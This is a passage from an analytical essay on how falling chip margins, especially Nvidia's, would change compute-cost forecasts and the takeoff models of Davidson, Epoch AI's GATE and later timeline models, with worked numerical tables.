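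### Forecasting cost and margin separately

These problems are easier to avoid if the forecaster projects manufacturing cost and margin separately, then combines them:

all-in cost per FLOP = chip manufacturing cost per FLOP / (1 − *m*) + all other costs per FLOP.

Manufacturing cost is forecast from chip speeds, yields and component prices, and margin from competition and supply. Other costs, such as the building, are kept separate so that a fall in chip prices doesn't lower them too.

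The projection below starts from the all-in cost of a FLOP on Rubin worked out earlier, which includes a 75% margin on the GPU and its memory. Manufacturing cost per FLOP then falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is roughly what romeo's assumptions for speed and manufacturing imply. The other costs per FLOP fall at the same rate. The projection covers two cases for late 2030, one in which the margin is still 75% and one in which it has halved to 37.5%.

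| Cents per quintillion FLOP | Late 2026 | Late 2030, 75% margin | Late 2030, 37.5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing cost | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Chip price | 32 | 11 | 4.5 |
| All other costs | 32 | 11 | 11 |
| All-in cost | 64 | 22 | 16 |
| Training compute for $10 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Halving the margin to 37.5% makes chips 2.5 times cheaper in 2030 than they would otherwise be, but a fixed budget buys only 1.43 times as much training compute. This is a fairly extreme case, since Nvidia would still have a 42% margin on a B200 even if it matched a TPU v6e at Google's own procurement cost.

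If the chip margin falls to 37.5% by 2030, the all-in cost of compute falls 1.42-fold a year between 2026 and 2030, although the technology improves only 1.3-fold a year. A forecaster who extended the faster trend to 2034 would expect compute to be 17 times cheaper than in 2026. If the margin stayed at 37.5% after 2030, compute would be only 12 times cheaper.

The rate of technical progress matters more than the margin here. The manufacturing cost of 16-bit speed improved only about 1.14-fold a year between the H100 and the B200. If chips and everything else improved 1.15-fold a year until 2030, the all-in cost would be 37 cents at a 75% margin and 26 cents at a 37.5% margin. Even 26 cents is more than the 22 cents buyers would pay with faster progress and an unchanged margin.

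Forecasting the margin alone can also mislead, because more expensive memory can lower the margin without lowering the price. If HBM at $53 per gigabyte cut Nvidia's margin on a Rubin GPU from 75% to 65%, a forecaster who expected the lower margin but left the manufacturing cost unchanged would wrongly predict a 29% price cut.

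## What does the floor change in models of AI takeoff?

Forecasts of training cost extend trends in spending and hardware. Models of AI takeoff add a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research and production behind the next generation of AI. Lower chip margins make compute cheaper, which speeds up the loop, but the effect is modest and depends on when the margins fall.

### Takeoff speed and effective compute

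Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines takeoff speed as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. The report weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

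Davidson measures the distance between the milestones in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

If better software halves the FLOP needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude, or OOM) as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. The evidence for this gap is weak. Comparing language models of different sizes suggests about five OOM, while comparing brain sizes suggests about two. Davidson considers anything from one to eight OOM plausible.

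A summary published by Open Philanthropy gives estimates of how long it takes to cross the gap. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year while developers devote a rising share of the world's chips to their largest run, then by 0.4 OOM a year once that share stops rising. At an average of 0.5 OOM a year, four OOM take eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI gradually takes over research and other work, gives five years with Davidson's best guesses. When he varies all the inputs, the median is about three years.

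### Why margins lie outside the mechanism

Cotra's forecast had FLOP per dollar follow a curve over time. Davidson makes it depend on research: each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The figure comes from GPUs sold between 2006 and 2022, whose FLOP per dollar grew at 28% a year while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%. (These are continuously compounded rates, so 28% means a factor of 1.32 each year.)

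Davidson expects annual research spending to grow at 17% a year instead of about 4% once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. If cumulative spending grew that fast, FLOP per dollar would double every nine months. Reaching that pace would take more than ten years, though, because the new spending is small at first compared with past spending.

A seller's profit does not affect this mechanism. Davidson treats FLOP per dollar as if it meant FLOP per chip, and dollars as if they meant the number of chips. He acknowledges that this ignores buyers bidding up the price of chips of a given quality. It also ignores falling prices. If Nvidia sold the same number of the same chips at half the price, neither FLOP per chip nor the number of chips would change.

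The ratio of 5.2 depends partly on margins, because the GPU trend behind it uses market prices. If margins had risen from 40% to 65% over those 16 years, removing that rise would increase the ratio to 5.8. The model therefore counts past changes in margins as returns to research, but has no way to represent future ones.

### How many months is it worth?

A forecaster can add a fall in margin by hand, as a one-time jump in FLOP per dollar. The time it saves is

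time saved = log₁₀(gain) / growth of effective compute in OOM per year.

The gain must be for a whole data centre, and earlier estimates put that gain between 1.5-fold and 2.6-fold. The last column below uses 0.8 OOM a year, the average speed in Davidson's five-year simulation.

| Fall in the cost of compute | OOM | Share of a 4-OOM gap | Time saved at 0.5 OOM a year | Time saved at 0.8 OOM a year |
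|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (no margin on accelerators) | 0.18 | 4% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 2-fold (no Nvidia margin on the whole rack) | 0.30 | 8% | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2.6-fold (the extreme H100 case) | 0.41 | 10% | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5-fold (chip price alone) | 0.70 | 17% | 17 months | 10 months |

The last row shows the error from applying the fall in chip prices to the whole system. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the gap, since one extra order of magnitude adds two years at the slower speed. In Davidson's simulations, takeoff lasts 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th.

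Margins would matter more if the gap were small. A gain of 1.5-fold to 2.6-fold would cover 18% to 41% of a gap of one order of magnitude, measured on a log scale.

The speed also varies around the average. A jump in FLOP per dollar saves roughly the time the simulation would have spent on the stretch it skips. Near the end of the gap, where AI does most of the research and effective compute grows very fast, the jump could save only weeks.

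### Before the gap or inside it

Suppose effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, and AI is on course to reach the 20% milestone in 2030 and the 100% milestone in 2038. If the cost of compute halves in 2028, both milestones arrive seven months earlier, so takeoff still lasts eight years. If the cost halves in 2034, only the second milestone arrives earlier, and takeoff shortens to 7.4 years. If margins fall gradually, only the part of the fall between the two milestones shortens takeoff.

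Recent forecasts make a fall in Nvidia's margin inside the gap more likely than it looked in 2023, when Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for AI doing over 99% of AI research and development. Davidson expects this work to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the two dates are not directly comparable. But if a takeoff of three to five years ended around late 2032, it would begin between late 2027 and late 2029. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, so a large fall in its margin may not come much before then.

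Margins could also rise during takeoff. SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia could charge about 40% more for its servers and still find buyers. Racks make up 68% of the cost of a Rubin data centre, so the increase would add 27% to the total. A developer with a fixed budget would lose 0.10 OOM of compute, or two and a half months at the slower speed.

### How hardware enters GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment in AI leads to automation, which raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary "social planner" decides how much to spend on chips, research and everything else, with the aim of making people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

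Hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of FLOP a year that a dollar of hardware can perform. One effective FLOP a year costs 1 / (*H* × *S*) dollars, where *S* is software efficiency. The starting value of *H*, about 10¹⁸, is based on a $30,000 H100 that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year.

Research then raises *H* according to

growth rate of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × *R*^λ,

where *R* is annual spending on hardware research, initially $100 billion. The default for λ is 0.14, so doubling *R* speeds up progress by only 10%. The default for φ is 0.077, which makes progress gradually harder as hardware improves. The constant θ is 0.192, chosen so that *H* initially grows at 27.5% a year.

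Growth also slows as *H* approaches a ceiling, set by default at 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar. The model multiplies the growth rate by

(log *H*max − log *H*) / (log *H*max − log *H*₀),

where *H*₀ is the starting value. This fraction starts at one and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The last equation makes fast expansion expensive. If the planner adds a fraction *x* of the world's existing compute in a year, the average cost of that compute, relative to its basic price, is

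[(1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1] / 8*x*

with the default settings. Adding 10% costs 1.3 times the basic price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times and adding 100% costs ten times. The planner also has to replace the 30% of compute that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

The defaults seem to make costs rise too steeply with growth to fit recent history. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With replacements included, the formula would put the cost of that growth at 21 times the basic price. Yet compute got cheaper over much of that period. One reason is that chipmakers could switch production capacity from other products to AI chips, which is easier than building factories.

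### A planner who pays Nvidia's margin

A social planner should count the labour, materials and machines used up in making a chip, but not Nvidia's profit, which is only a transfer from the buyer to Nvidia's shareholders. *GATE* uses a planner partly to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". But the $30,000 price results from a market structure in which a seller can charge several times what its product costs to make.

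The table shows the starting value at other H100 costs. The last two rows use the earlier estimate for an H100 campus, which includes servers, networking, buildings and power.

| Cost per H100 | Starting value of *H* (FLOP a year per dollar) |
|---|---|
| $40,000 (price in the parameter appendix) | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| $30,000 (price in the main text) | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| $4,500 (the $30,000 price without an 85% margin) | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
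| $3,100 (Raymond James's manufacturing cost) | 10 × 10¹⁸ |
| $66,000 (whole system, at market price) | 0.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| $48,400 (whole system, without the chip margin) | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The main text and the appendix give different prices, but both figures round to 10¹⁸. At manufacturing cost, the starting value is ten times higher, at the top of the plausible range given in the appendix.

The whole-system figures are lower than the default value even with Nvidia's margin removed. The paper mentions the cost of cooling, power and networking, but the default leaves them out. This makes compute look too cheap, and the effect is larger than the opposite error from including the margin. Removing the margin without adding the cost of the rest of the data centre would therefore make the default less accurate.

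Other inputs would also have to change. Initial spending on compute is $200 billion a year at market prices, enough to buy 6.7 million H100s at $30,000 each. At $3,100 each, the same money would buy 65 million, over six times JPMorgan's estimate of all the AI chips shipped in 2025. To keep the number of chips realistic, initial spending would have to fall to about $20 billion. The planner would then start with the same hardware, but each additional chip would cost much less, so it would presumably want more of them.

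If a user represents a fall in margin partway through a simulation as a tenfold rise in *H*, later research becomes less productive, as though engineers had used up a decade's worth of good ideas. From the default starting point, growth in *H* would drop from 27.5% to 18% a year. It would be better to keep the margin *m* separate, so that research changes *H* and competition changes *m*. The planner would then buy *H* × (1 − *m*) FLOP a year per dollar, with *H* measured at manufacturing cost.

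The ceiling includes no margin. It multiplies the most arithmetic a chip could do per joule by the energy a dollar could buy, with electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and spreads the result over ten years. This leaves out the cost of making the chip. About one of the five orders of magnitude between the starting value and the ceiling is therefore the difference between an H100's price and its manufacturing cost, which only research can close in *GATE*.

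The appendix's choices of numerical precision matter at least as much as the margin. The ceiling assumes 4-bit arithmetic, but the starting value uses the H100's 16-bit speed. With the appendix's own energy figure for 16 bits, the ceiling would be about 10²², a tenth of the default.

The appendix also uses Davidson's value of 5.2 for the returns to hardware research, but multiplies the effect of spending by 0.35 to convert money into research labour, although Davidson had already measured research in dollars. With this adjustment, when research spending doubles steadily, each doubling yields only about 1.8 doublings of *H*, so hardware responds to extra money about a third as strongly as in his model.

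### One developer and the world

Suppose manufacturers can make ten million accelerators this year, and ten developers buy a million each. If Nvidia halves the price for one developer, that developer can buy two million with the same budget and double the size of its largest training run, leaving eight million for the other nine. If Nvidia halves the price for everyone, the developers' shares need not change, and total compute does not increase because the supply of chips is fixed.

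Davidson separates these effects by treating spending on the largest training run as world spending on compute multiplied by the share that goes to that run. He expects the share to grow about threefold a year after the wake-up, up to roughly 10% of the world's compute. A discount for one developer raises that developer's share, while a general fall in margins does not raise the share or, at first, the number of chips.

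He also describes a faster route, in which one large buyer contracts for most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times more compute than any before it. JPMorgan expected 16.3 million AI chips to ship in 2026. If all of them had the same price and manufacturing cost as a B200, half would sell for $285 billion and cost $52 billion to manufacture, which is close to OpenAI's compute budget for the year. The chips would also need about 19 gigawatts of data centres, and Nvidia would have no reason to sell at cost while other customers were waiting. But a government or a chip maker with its own AI lab might get much closer to the manufacturing cost than an ordinary customer could.

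Over a longer period, lower margins could increase the supply of chips. If Nvidia's margin fell from 80% to 50% and customers spent the same amount, suppliers would receive 2.5 times as much money, enough for 2.5 times as many chips at the old component prices.

However, *GATE* gives estimates of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a new factory's construction to production, and Davidson found figures of two to five years. Until the new factories open, much of the extra money would go into higher component prices. In a three-year takeoff, a factory begun at the 20% milestone would start production more than halfway through.

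The planner in *GATE* faces the same limit because expanding quickly adds costs. A budget that would expand the world's compute by 50% in a year, before replacements, would expand it by 60% if hardware were 1.5 times cheaper, and by only 125% if hardware were ten times cheaper. The rest of the savings would be spent on the added cost of expanding so quickly.

Davidson guessed that the world's supply of chips would grow by about 22% a year after the wake-up, with a range of 10% to 40%. Combined with the historical improvement in GPUs, that implies 1.65-fold annual growth in compute, half the actual rate since 2022. Some of the difference comes from capacity that manufacturers switched from other products to AI chips, and they have little left to switch in HBM and advanced packaging.

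Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects ASML's lithography machines to be the main limit on AI compute by 2030. He also said that Nvidia had secured TSMC capacity early and that Google was having trouble getting enough. Google already pays much less than Nvidia's customers for each unit of computing speed, but this has not guaranteed it a plentiful supply of chips.

### Could lower margins slow progress?

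High margins fund research and attract rivals who do their own. At the pace of the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earns about $346 billion a year in gross profit, more than three times what *GATE* assumes the whole world spends on hardware research.

Losing some of this research would matter much more in Davidson's model than in *GATE*. Suppose the loss of margins lets a dollar buy 1.5 times as much compute but halves annual research spending. In Davidson's model, FLOP per dollar would at first grow at 13% a year instead of 26%, and the lost progress would cancel the saving in about three years. With the defaults in *GATE*, growth would drop only from 27.5% to 25%, and the saving would take about 16 years to disappear.

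Halving research is an extreme assumption. If Nvidia cut the B200's price to $11,100, which would match Google's cost for a TPU v6e, it would still earn $4,700 in gross profit on each chip, more than twice the chip's share of Blackwell's development cost. A moderate fall in margins would therefore leave Nvidia enough to pay for new designs.

High margins may lead rivals to respond sooner, because a start-up that expects to sell accelerators at an 80% margin can justify a much larger research budget than one that expects 40%. But its designs would add little to the world's compute while all chipmakers competed for the same limited supplies of memory and packaging. The research lost to lower margins would matter mainly in later generations of chips, after those supplies had grown.

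### AI that lowers the floor

AI could also reduce manufacturing costs, for example by finding ways to raise packaging yields, and make each new design cheaper to develop. Lower manufacturing costs would help suppliers, but buyers would benefit little as long as a shortage let memory makers keep prices high.

Faster chips would lower the cost per FLOP much further. In Davidson's model, automating half the tasks in hardware research at least doubles the research done each year, because people can concentrate on the other half. At recent growth rates, this would add about 26 percentage points a year to the growth of FLOP per dollar. After 19 months, the extra progress would equal a 1.5-fold saving from lower margins, and further progress could follow.

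Physical equipment limits how much AI workers can raise output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines could raise the economy's output about sixfold but the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. If chip factories resemble the rest of the economy in this respect, AI would improve chip designs much sooner than it could multiply chip production.

Compute prices might rise even as manufacturing costs fall. Davidson uses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain. Renting enough chips to match that speed cost about $10 an hour at the time. One B200 running at 40% of its peak now reaches it. By the earlier estimates, a B200 costs $1.98 an hour to own and power if the chip is bought at the market price, or $1.16 if it is bought at manufacturing cost. If AI at that speed could do the work of someone paid $50 an hour, employers would bid rents far above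 both figures until there were enough chips to meet demand.

Davidson suggests in a footnote that the supply of chips could become the main limit on how many AIs anyone could run. If so, margins would widen during takeoff. The floor would still matter for deciding how many chips to make, since each one would earn back its production cost within days or weeks, but it would be a poor guide to the price of compute.

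### Newer models

More recent models tend to work with quantities of compute instead of prices, as Dean does. AI Futures Project presents its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as a successor to Davidson's model and GATE, but the model takes compute growth as an input and focuses on how AI automates software research. METR simplified that model from 33 parameters to eight and based its median forecast on current rates of compute growth.

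This avoids treating profit as a production cost, but it leaves out how lower prices affect the amount of compute people buy. A user can add a fall in margin only by assuming that compute grows faster. If a 1.5-fold saving eventually led to 1.5 times as much compute worldwide, the increase would equal four months of growth at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. The increase from a 2.6-fold saving would equal ten months of growth. These estimates are close to the results for Davidson's model, and they assume that manufacturers could make all the extra chips.

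Forethought, the research institute where Davidson now works, distinguishes three AI feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or produces more chips. A lower margin does not itself improve a chip or build a factory, so it can affect the two hardware loops only through investment. The software loop can run on chips that developers already own, whatever they paid for them.

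Margins matter even less if the software loop is strong. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that AI would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years. At 0.5 OOM a year, three years of progress is 1.5 OOM. If that progress took one year, a 1.5-fold fall in the cost of compute would save about six weeks.
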